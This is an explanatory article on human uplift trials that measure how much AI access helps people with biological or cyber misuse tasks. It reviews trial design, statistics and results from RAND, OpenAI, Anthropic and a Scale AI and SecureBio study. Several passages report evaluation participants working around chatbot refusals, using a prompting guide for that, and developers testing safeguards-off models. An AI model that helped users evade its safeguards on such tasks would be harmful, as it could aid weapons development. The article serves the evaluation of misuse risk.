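# Human uplift trials as a measure of AI misuse risk, and whether they work for any kind of AI

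## What an uplift trial compares and how to read its result

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit a group of people, give only some of them the AI system and set everyone the same task. Human uplift is the change that access causes in their results. Economists use the same design to study AI at work. In research on misuse, the task stands in for something harmful, such as a step towards a biological weapon or a break-in to a computer network. Researchers want to know whether a person who intends harm would succeed more often with this AI than without it.

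Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. The UK government document *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes uplift evaluations as assessing how bad actors might use an AI system for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Other bodies count any gain in human performance, harmful or not. A team from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring scheme for AI safety researchers, objects to the term in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) because it presupposes an improvement. Access to an AI can leave people no better off, or worse off, so uplift in a trial may be zero or negative.

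AI developers took up the question of uplift through their safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. An early example is the trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, the company presented the trial as part of its Preparedness Framework and as a possible "tripwire" for closer investigation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading developers have since committed to regular tests for dangerous abilities. Uplift trials are one way to run these tests.

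### Why a score for the AI alone is not enough

The usual test of an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the system completes by itself. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so developers can compare each new model with the last. But they do not measure how much a model helps a person. Even if a model answers 95 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, a person with no training may not know what to ask it, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to act on a right one. The same person might also have found the answers with a search engine, in which case the model adds nothing. Benchmarks can understate a model's usefulness too, because a model that fails at a whole task may still supply the one piece of knowledge that a fairly capable person lacks.

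*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, the design medicine uses to test drugs.) The paper also discusses red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Red-teamers interact with the system, but they usually have no comparison group, so their findings give no reliable estimate of how much the system adds.

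### How researchers build a trial

Researchers start from a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route, and what holds them back now. The UK government commissioned *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* from RAND, an American research organisation, and the trial focused on attackers less skilled than expert hackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift has no clear meaning until someone specifies the actor and the resources. For a lone, low-skilled actor with little money, uplift might mean finishing a procedure with limited materials and no new equipment.

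The choice of actor is open to dispute. The forum essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax attackers of 2001 were not novices, and favors trials of people who have some expertise but lack particular pieces of knowledge. A trial of complete beginners could find no uplift even if the AI was already useful to people with some expertise.

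Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they design a stand-in task, such as one that uses a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. The practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off between following a route from start to finish and examining a few steps closely. Several distrusted tasks in which participants only write a plan. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly criticized two early studies for basing their conclusions about the risk of an attack on people's ability to plan one or find information for it. Any stand-in also leaves out other routes to the same harm, so finding no uplift on one route is little evidence about the untested ones.

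Terrorists and criminals do not volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students, professionals or members of the public who resemble the actors in the threat model on the traits that seem to matter. Many trials use novices, who have little or no training in the field tested, though each study sets its own limit on how much. Convenient samples can mislead because an AI company's employees may be more technically adept than most attackers, and people with security clearance may know too much. Researchers also pay bonuses for reaching milestones, because bored volunteers might give up where a real attacker would persist.

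Researchers then randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which gets the AI, or a control arm, which does not. This lets them make a causal claim even though they can observe each participant's result only with the AI or only without it. If people chose for themselves, those who opted for the AI might be more motivated or more able, and their success would prove little about the AI. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. The control arm's success rate therefore estimates what the treatment arm would have achieved without the AI, and any difference beyond chance variation is an effect of access to it.

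Researchers compare the arms as randomly assigned, including treatment participants who hardly used the AI, because excluding those people would bring back the self-selection that randomisation removed. Control participants must also not use the AI. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients can seldom get hold of the drug. Control participants in an uplift trial can open a chatbot at home, and if they do, the trial understates uplift by shrinking the difference between the arms. Some researchers therefore monitor computer use, lend out restricted laptops or let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI.

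The tools that the control arm may use determine what "without the AI" means. Most misuse trials allow the internet but no AI tools. The two have become harder to separate as search engines build in AI answers, and McCaslin and colleagues describe attempts to limit the control arm to the online resources of 2023. A trial that lets the control arm use current search engines instead measures what the tested system adds to the AI that people already have.

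Developers may give the treatment arm a safeguards-off model, a version without some or all of its refusals or safety filters, when the aim is to learn the most that a misuser could get from it. Researchers also have to consider elicitation, which means getting an AI system to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or user training. For example, participants may not realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Training can teach them this, but it can also pass on knowledge of the subject, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving AI training to both arms.

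Participants know whether they have an AI, which can affect how they work. Some control participants lose heart, while others work harder to prove that they can manage without one. Researchers can at least blind the graders by removing names and anything that shows which group the work came from, and by shuffling its order. Two or more graders can mark the same work to check whether they agree.

Careful teams pre-register the trial by publishing the main outcome, the planned analysis and the rules for excluding participants before they collect data. Suppose researchers measure 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups and call a result a finding if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. They run 48 tests and can expect two or three findings even if the AI has no effect. A team that named its main outcome in advance cannot present one of these chance findings as the result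 it was looking for.

### Reading the numbers

In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 10 succeed without the AI and 20 succeed with it. The risk difference is the treatment arm's success rate minus the control arm's, here 20 per cent minus 10 per cent, or 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the treatment arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, here 2.0. A risk ratio of 1 means no uplift. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.)

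Readers need both figures. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 also has a risk ratio of 2.0, but it adds one success per thousand people, compared with a hundred in the invented trial.

Another 200 people would have given somewhat different counts. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for a risk ratio is usually calculated on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100) = √0.13, or about 0.36. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and 1.96 standard errors either side of it gives a range of −0.014 to 1.400. Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.99 to 4.05, so the trial is compatible with anything from almost no effect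 to a quadrupling of the success rate.

The same data give a risk difference with an interval of about 0.2 to 19.8 points, which just excludes zero, while the interval for the ratio just includes 1. The two calculations use different approximations and here give opposite answers on whether the uplift is statistically significant, which is a good reason to look at the whole interval. For a safety decision its upper end matters most, because a developer can rule out a large uplift only if the upper end is small.

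Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By convention, a trial detects an effect when chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5 per cent of the time. If the AI doubles the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial with 100 people per arm has a power of about 51 per cent. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which would take about 200 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims about AI, which raises the number to about 340 per arm.

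The problem is much worse when success is rare. In each row below, the AI doubles the success rate, and the rows differ only in the success rate without the AI (standard approximations, 5 per cent significance threshold).

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Expected successes, 100 people per arm | Power with 100 people per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
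| 10% | 20% | 10 and 20 | about 51% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 and 10 | about 27% | about 435 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 and 2 | under 10% | about 2,300 |

With one success in the control arm and two in the treatment arm, the risk ratio is still 2.0, but its interval runs from about 0.2 to 22. One more success in the control arm would halve the ratio to 1.0, and one more in the treatment arm would raise it to 3.0. If nobody succeeds in either arm, the ratio is undefined, and the true rate in each arm could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Hard tasks produce such low counts, and the tasks that matter most for catastrophic misuse are hard. In the laboratory trial that prompted *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, 5.2 per cent of the AI arm and 6.6 per cent of the internet arm completed the full procedure, a handful of people in each arm.

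Few teams can recruit enough people to solve this problem. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees, on subjects from biology to software engineering, and the median study had 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people evenly between two arms would have about a 31 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. Low power also distorts positive results. With 100 people per arm and success rates in this range, only observed differences of roughly 10 points or more are statistically significant, so a trial that detects a true effect of 5 points must overstate it.

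One remedy is to score intermediate steps, which more people complete. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* questions whether researchers should aim for a single test of whether uplift occurred. It favors several well-defined measurements along the procedure, together with close observation of how participants use the AI. This yields more information per participant, which helps when each one takes days of supervised work. Intermediate scores don't replace the final outcome, because people who get further through the early steps with an AI may all fail at the same later one. Each added measurement also raises the chance of a false finding unless the researchers name their main outcome in advance.

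Even a precise result covers only the conditions of the trial. The *Principles and Guidelines* include a template sentence for reporting a result. Applied to the invented trial, with some details added, it would read: among 200 students without laboratory training, assignment to this version of this model raised the success rate on this task by an estimated 10 percentage points, compared with internet access alone, over five days. Safety decisions usually concern something broader. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users perform with an AI today with how well they would perform after some years of practice with it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, whereas companies often have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR also says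 it is unknown whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI on biology outside the laboratory.

### The claim that the method fits any AI

Every quantity in the invented trial comes from counting the people who succeed and the people who fail. The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI was trained, how large it is, or whether it produces text or something else. One can therefore argue that an uplift trial should apply to any AI system, whatever its architecture, because it measures only human outcomes. Similarly, a drug trial can show that patients recover more often before anyone understands why the drug works. The *Principles and Guidelines* takes this position for its own rules, describing them as methodological and applicable to trials of "any AI system", general-purpose or specialised. On this view, researchers could run the same trial on a chatbot, a protein-design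 program, or a future system that has nothing in common with today's language models.

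## Trials graded on written plans

The invented trial counted people who succeeded. In the earliest published trials of AI and biological weapons, participants only wrote a plan or a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory procedure), and experts marked it. Researchers compared the average marks in the treatment and control arms, and some divided one by the other to get a score ratio. A score ratio of 2 means that the plans written with AI earned twice as many marks on a particular scale. Unlike a risk ratio of 2, it doesn't mean that twice as many people would succeed, and it would change if the graders allotted their marks differently.

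### Two early trials without a significant result

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial with two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Teams of three people played armed groups planning a large biological attack. The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and assigned three teams to each. One team had only the internet, one had the internet and a large language model (LLM) called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The control arm therefore had four teams and the treatment arm had eight. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. The researchers did not name the models, to avoid giving a false impression of any one product. Both models had their usual safeguards, and the teams received a short prompting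 guide that covered ways around refusals.

Four experts in biology and four in security marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each judging only their own side. They first marked alone and then met for two days. The expert who had given a plan its lowest mark explained why, the expert who had given the highest replied, and the experts marked again. The researchers combined the biology and operations marks using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. A plan with marks of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with 3 and 3 gets 3.0. An ordinary average would give both plans 3.0, even though an attack fails if either side fails.

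The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the teams without one 3.52. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time, so Mouton and colleagues reported no significant difference. They concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack. But the reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of a chatbot, so the trial cannot rule out that a chatbot raised the average score from 3.5 to 4.3. The researchers estimated that they could have detected only a difference of about 1 point or more, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the sample would need to be about twenty times larger. They also acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence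 of risk".

Refusals also affected the result. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams returned to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but sometimes only on the fourth or fifth attempt, and its teams lost time checking its answers. One team that praised LLM B wrote the lowest-scoring plan of the 12. The trial therefore estimates how much two products with safeguards helped, and gives no estimate for a model without safeguards.

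The researchers also ran three extra teams, all with a chatbot, and these teams' scores differed far more than the average scores of the trial's two arms. Two of the teams had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals, and scored 5.24, the highest in the trial. Its plan was graded less demandingly, because only four experts marked it and they didn't discuss it. Discussion had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. After reading the chat logs, the researchers attributed the third team's score to diligent reading of published papers, not to the chatbot. With so few teams, differences between the people chosen could easily outweigh any effect of the AI.

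OpenAI tested GPT-4 with individuals instead of teams, and for hours instead of weeks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered five questions, one for each stage in making a biological threat, and each question concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete route. They worked under supervision in sessions of up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in about three.

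Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the questions and the marking scheme. One of its experts, with a doctorate in virology, marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the marks. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. The gains for students were 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 made no clear difference to how original the answers were, how long people took or how hard they found the questions.

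None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Five outcomes, five questions and two groups make 50 possible comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.1 per cent. OpenAI noted in a footnote that total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without the correction. A team that had pre-registered total accuracy as its only outcome could have reported a significant uplift from the same data. OpenAI reported no such plan, so the trial is best read as suggestive evidence of an effect, with too few participants to confirm it.

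The gain in completeness may also have come from graders rewarding the extra detail in the model's long answers. Language models tend to write at length, whereas people who search the internet often leave out details they found. OpenAI raised this possibility itself and called for further study.

OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right test for a warning system. Conventional statistics guard mainly against false alarms, but missing a real uplift may do more damage. The company had not decided how large a gain would matter. As a rough marker of concern, it counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every question, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift and a starting point for further work. It did not tie the trial to a decision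 about releasing a model.

### The planning trial behind the safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matches safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 is for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as the first real test of the policy, which included a pledge not to release certain models until the company had adequate safeguards.

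Anthropic published its evidence in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards issued with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the treatment arms also had a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its research tools. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

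Participants without Claude scored an average of 25 per cent. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42 per cent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated the ratio of scores with Claude to scores without it as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

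The Opus 4 result was under the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out ASL-3 abilities. The uncertainty in the figures supports that caution. Anthropic reported a margin of ±13 percentage points on both the control and Opus 4 averages. Even if those margins are standard deviations among nine people per group, the interpretation that gives the narrowest range, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. The trial was too small to show that the true ratio was below 2.8.

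No result in this trial could have reached the upper threshold. Because the control arm averaged 25 per cent, even an average of 100 per cent in the treatment arm would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means the difference between the averages, the most that any model could have achieved was 0.75. The trial could therefore fail to clear a model, but it could not have shown by these criteria that a model was clearly dangerous. In its general account of its tests, Anthropic gives uplift trials the opposite role. It describes most tests as "rule-out" evaluations, which establish that a model is below a threshold, and says that the harder "rule-in" evaluations, which show that a model has crossed one, typically involve human uplift trials.

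Anthropic based the decision on other evidence as well as the trial. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some steps toward a weapon. Opus 4 also did much better than its predecessor on computer-based virology tasks it carried out by itself. Sonnet 4's results on the same tests were less worrying, and Anthropic released it under the lower ASL-2 standard. Anthropic had run the uplift trial with an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, but did not expect further testing to change that decision.

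The ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 include measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic later described them as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision to apply the protections. The planning trial reasonably supports the limited claim that Anthropic could not exclude the danger, but it would be poor support for the claim that Opus 4 enables a novice to build a weapon, because every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic also had no laboratory evidence of uplift, since its small 2024 pilot with basic biology procedures had found no evidence that Claude improved performance,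 according to the Brazilian news site Último Segundo.

Few other developers published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited Anthropic with one trial and listed none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. It omits OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, presumably because the comparison covers newer models. Meta reportedly mentioned a trial with novices in the Llama 4 model card but gave no results or numbers, so outsiders cannot assess it.

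### Trials with PhD-level biologists

To test for ASL-4, Anthropic needed people more like the staff of a state programme, so it asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write the full protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the task and the marking scheme, which lists 18 critical failures, each of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. For the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic pre-registered two results that it would treat as an important signal of growing ability: a score ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the treatment arm.

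The table gives the results for three models on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic reported the scores with AI and their ratios to the control scores. Dividing each score by its ratio gives the approximate control score.

| Model | Score with AI | Approximate control score | Score ratio | Critical failures with AI (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
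| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Both arms had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time helped the control arm too, so Anthropic compared each model only with the control arm from its own trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the control score from the Opus 4 trial would have given a ratio of about 2.4, which is above the threshold, but some of that apparent uplift would have come from the two extra days.

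The measured ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. It would have reached 2 if the control average had been 0.334 instead of about 0.339. That difference of half a point on a hundred-point scale is far smaller than the chance variation in any trial of this kind, so a ratio just below the threshold is nearly the same evidence about the model as one just above it.

Anthropic nevertheless decided that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards and released it under ASL-3, although its ratio of 1.97 was just under the expert threshold of 2. Earlier that year, Anthropic had strengthened protections for Opus 4 because its ratio of 2.53 was close to the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic explained that the thresholds had different purposes. It had set 2.8 as the upper limit of acceptable risk, but called the expert thresholds highly conservative and meant them as a sign to look more closely. Under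 its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence, and crossing a threshold in one test does not settle the decision.

The other evidence on Opus 4.5 was mixed. The model stayed below the threshold on three of six short computational biology tasks. An outside expert who questioned it for two days judged some of its ideas for enhanced threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. The decision is defensible on this evidence, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the thresholds and the trial results, which makes the thresholds less useful as a public commitment.

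For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, Anthropic reportedly had 33 PhD-level biologists write protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Even the best protocols were not fully workable. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.7, lower than the 1.97 for the older Opus 4.5, but these ratios could rank the two models only if the trials used the same task and comparable control groups.

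Score ratios also become less sensitive as the control arm improves. With a control average of 0.25, a perfect treatment arm would have a ratio of 4, but with a control average of 0.37 the maximum is 2.7. A fixed threshold of 2 then requires a treatment average of at least 0.74. The difference between the averages, here 0.27, is less affected by this problem.

### Why every plan can fail while the average rises

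Participants in these trials wrote better plans with newer models, but the plans still contained fatal errors. Both can be true because marks add up across steps, while an attack needs every step to work. Suppose a protocol has 18 points at which it could fail, all equally likely to go wrong and independent of one another. If an average of 5.8 go wrong, each point has about a 68 per cent chance of going right, and the chance that all 18 do is about 1 in 1,100.

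The same calculation for Opus 4, with an average of 8.36 failures, gives about 1 in 76,000. A moderate fall in the number of errors therefore makes a flawless protocol roughly 70 times more likely, but still very rare. At Anthropic's threshold of 4.5 failures, the chance would be about 1 in 180. Real errors are not independent, since a person who understands one step well probably understands others, so flawless protocols would be more common than calculated here. A trial with a few dozen participants could still easily contain none, even if the AI brought people much closer to success.

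A marking scheme can make it harder for a good average to hide a fatal error. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and operations scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the result for a plan that is weak in either one. One of their teams with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, for a combined score of 2.37. OpenAI's graders gave no marks for later steps in a category if the participant had missed a preliminary one. Anthropic reported critical failures separately from the total score.

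A single score still doesn't show why a plan failed. Walsh points out that none of the RAND teams, with or without a chatbot, wrote a plan that was likely to succeed, but that the plans may have differed meaningfully in what was wrong with them. One might fail for lack of a fact that anyone could look up, and another for lack of a skill that takes years to learn. Mouton and colleagues made a similar point about their own scores and proposed dividing them into more specific categories.

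Fatal errors in written plans can make a real attack look less likely to succeed than it is, because participants had one attempt and no feedback. A real group could try a step, see it fail and correct the plan, or spend months on it instead of days. But even a flawless plan would not produce a weapon. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Mouton and colleagues cite, compares planning an attack with planning to win an Olympic medal. Anthropic calls trials of written plans substantially weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, in which people also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down). Leaving out feedback makes the risk look smaller, leaving out the practical work makes it look larger, and the trials do not show which effect is greater.

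### Who marks the plans

Few people know enough about biological weapons to judge a plan, and the same organisations work on several of the tests. Two of the eight graders in the RAND trial came from Gryphon Scientific, which also wrote and marked the OpenAI questions. Deloitte marked the plans in Anthropic's acquisition trial, designed the expert trial and supplied the specialists who questioned Claude Opus 4. If Deloitte's specialists misjudged the importance of a step, the error would have affected several of Anthropic's tests. Agreement between those tests is therefore weaker evidence than if separate organisations had done the work.

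The marks also depend on how the graders work. Discussion among the RAND experts changed the average mark by more than twice the estimated effect of the chatbots. Deloitte revised its marking scheme between rounds of Anthropic's acquisition trial, so Anthropic had to restate the result for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to make it comparable. In a separate test of written answers about biological weapons, Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. Such variation doesn't necessarily favour either group, but it adds noise to trials that are already small.

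### Whether experts gain more than novices

The OpenAI trial is the usual source for the idea that experts gain more from AI than novices, since its experts improved their accuracy by 0.88 points and its students by 0.25. But the experts had a version of GPT-4 with the safeguards off, while the students had the standard version. An automated search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'. OpenAI also observed students spending a good deal of time trying to get round the safeguards. The trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version, because OpenAI did not give both versions to people in both groups.

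Experts could plausibly gain more than novices even from the same model. OpenAI noticed that experts asked more detailed questions, and they are better placed to spot a wrong answer. If a marking scheme gives no credit for steps after an early mistake, it could also hide help that the AI gave novices with those later steps. On the other hand, experts may have less to gain because they already know much of what the model could tell them. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it. However, OpenAI warned that its students were older and more experienced than it had intended, and it drew no firm conclusions from comparing the groups.

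Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 suggest the opposite. Novices planning an acquisition improved from 25 to 63 per cent (a gain of 38 points, or a ratio of 2.53). PhD-level biologists writing a virus protocol improved from about 27 to 50 per cent (a gain of about 22 points, or a ratio of 1.82). Both groups used models with safeguards off, so refusals probably don't explain the difference. However, the groups did different tasks, and the experts' task was probably harder.

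The low scores of the inexperienced RAND teams do not settle the question either. Both teams had chatbots, and no similar team worked with only the internet, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without AI. To settle it, a trial would need novices and experts to attempt the same task with the same model, and a control arm for each group. The answer would still depend partly on the measure, because a novice who improves from 5 to 15 per cent makes a larger relative gain than an expert who improves from 40 to 70 per cent, but gains fewer marks.

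## Trials scored on computer-based biology tasks

Questions with a fixed answer key largely avoid the disagreements between graders that affect written plans. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind with novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats. SecureBio had written five of the eight task sets.

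### Two groups of novices

The researchers defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to describe their own backgrounds. They recruited 57 people in two groups. Ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months, these ten answered questions from six of the task sets, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. Because each person worked in both arms, differences in ability could not favour one of them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to an arm for a coding task, and most did only one.

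Participants had up to an hour and a half per question for most of the question sets. Coding tasks allowed more time, and the longest, Long-Form Virology, allowed up to 13 hours, two of them for reading and the rest for six linked parts. Every half hour, participants entered their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last entry.

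Participants in the treatment arm could use several AI models through one tool, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic released it halfway through the study, but only 11 per cent of participants used it. The RAND and Anthropic trials had tested one model at a time, whereas a person planning harm could put the same question to several and compare the answers. Control participants used Google search without its AI summaries. The tool recorded every request to its own models, but the researchers could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere.

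### How much the AI helped

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but they label the 95 per cent confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one for an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. They also estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. At 5 per cent, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a chance of about 18 per cent, close to their estimate. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached about 21 per cent.

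The figures therefore fit an odds ratio better, and novices with AI were probably about three and a half times as accurate as novices without it. Converting the ends of the interval the same way gives a range of about 2.4 to 5.3 times, so the effect is still large.

Novices with AI did better than the control arm on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, they scored 27.7 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for the control arm. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set about more dangerous organisms, the scores were 41.3 and 10.4 per cent. Novices with AI scored 5.4 times as high as the control arm on the first test and 4.0 times as high on the second, although the gap in percentage points was larger on the second (30.9 against 22.6).

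The ratio for the virology test is high partly because the control score is close to what guessing would earn, so almost any real help would produce a large ratio. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a participant must pick out every correct one. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.

The largest gain came on a coding task in which participants divided a genetic sequence into fragments. The treatment arm scored 77.8 per cent and the control arm 16.7 per cent. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models do best on well-documented tasks that consist mainly of writing code, which may explain why they helped so much here. On another coding task, every participant in both arms scored zero, so the trial could not measure uplift on it.

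Long-Form Virology was the exception, with the control arm scoring 58.2 per cent and the treatment arm 53.4, a difference well within chance. The researchers gave everyone the published paper that describes the method behind the task, and they suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from help with finding information. But only about 15 people across both arms attempted the task, too few to show that the AI made no difference. The researchers also left part of the instructions out of the participants' version and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part.

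The rest of the trial has weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. The ten people who answered the question sets alternated between arms in a fixed order, which protects less against bias than a random order. Participants could use what they learned from a model on later questions without AI, which would shrink the measured uplift. The researchers also paid these participants by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. They argue this removed any reason to cheat, but it also removed a reason to persist with a hard question, especially for people who knew they would have AI again on the next one. Lower effort in the control arm would exaggerate the uplift.

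Some participants had worked on testing language models before, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. The results for six of the eight task sets also depend on how just ten people happened to work, although they worked through some 200 questions between them.

### Novices with AI against experts without it

Four of the task sets also had scores from biology experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7 per cent against the experts' 22.2 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3 against 31.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques, with 32.5 per cent against the novices' 25.3.

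The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, compared with up to 90 for novices, and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the virologists answered questions chosen to match their own specialities, so unfamiliarity with the methods doesn't explain their low score. The comparison supports the claim that AI can make up for missing knowledge on questions like these, but it doesn't show whether novices or experts gain more, because no expert had the AI.

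### The capability that novices left unused

The researchers also gave the questions to the models in an AI-alone run, a test in which no human contributes skill. They can therefore measure both the uplift between the two arms and the gap between the AI-alone score and the assisted person's score, calculated as the first minus the second. This gap is capability that the person had access to but failed to use.

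The table gives the scores on the two virus-related tests. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the AI-alone scores are SecureBio's results for two of the models supplied in the trial. SecureBio tested the models on all 322 questions, while the trial used 60, so the comparison is approximate.

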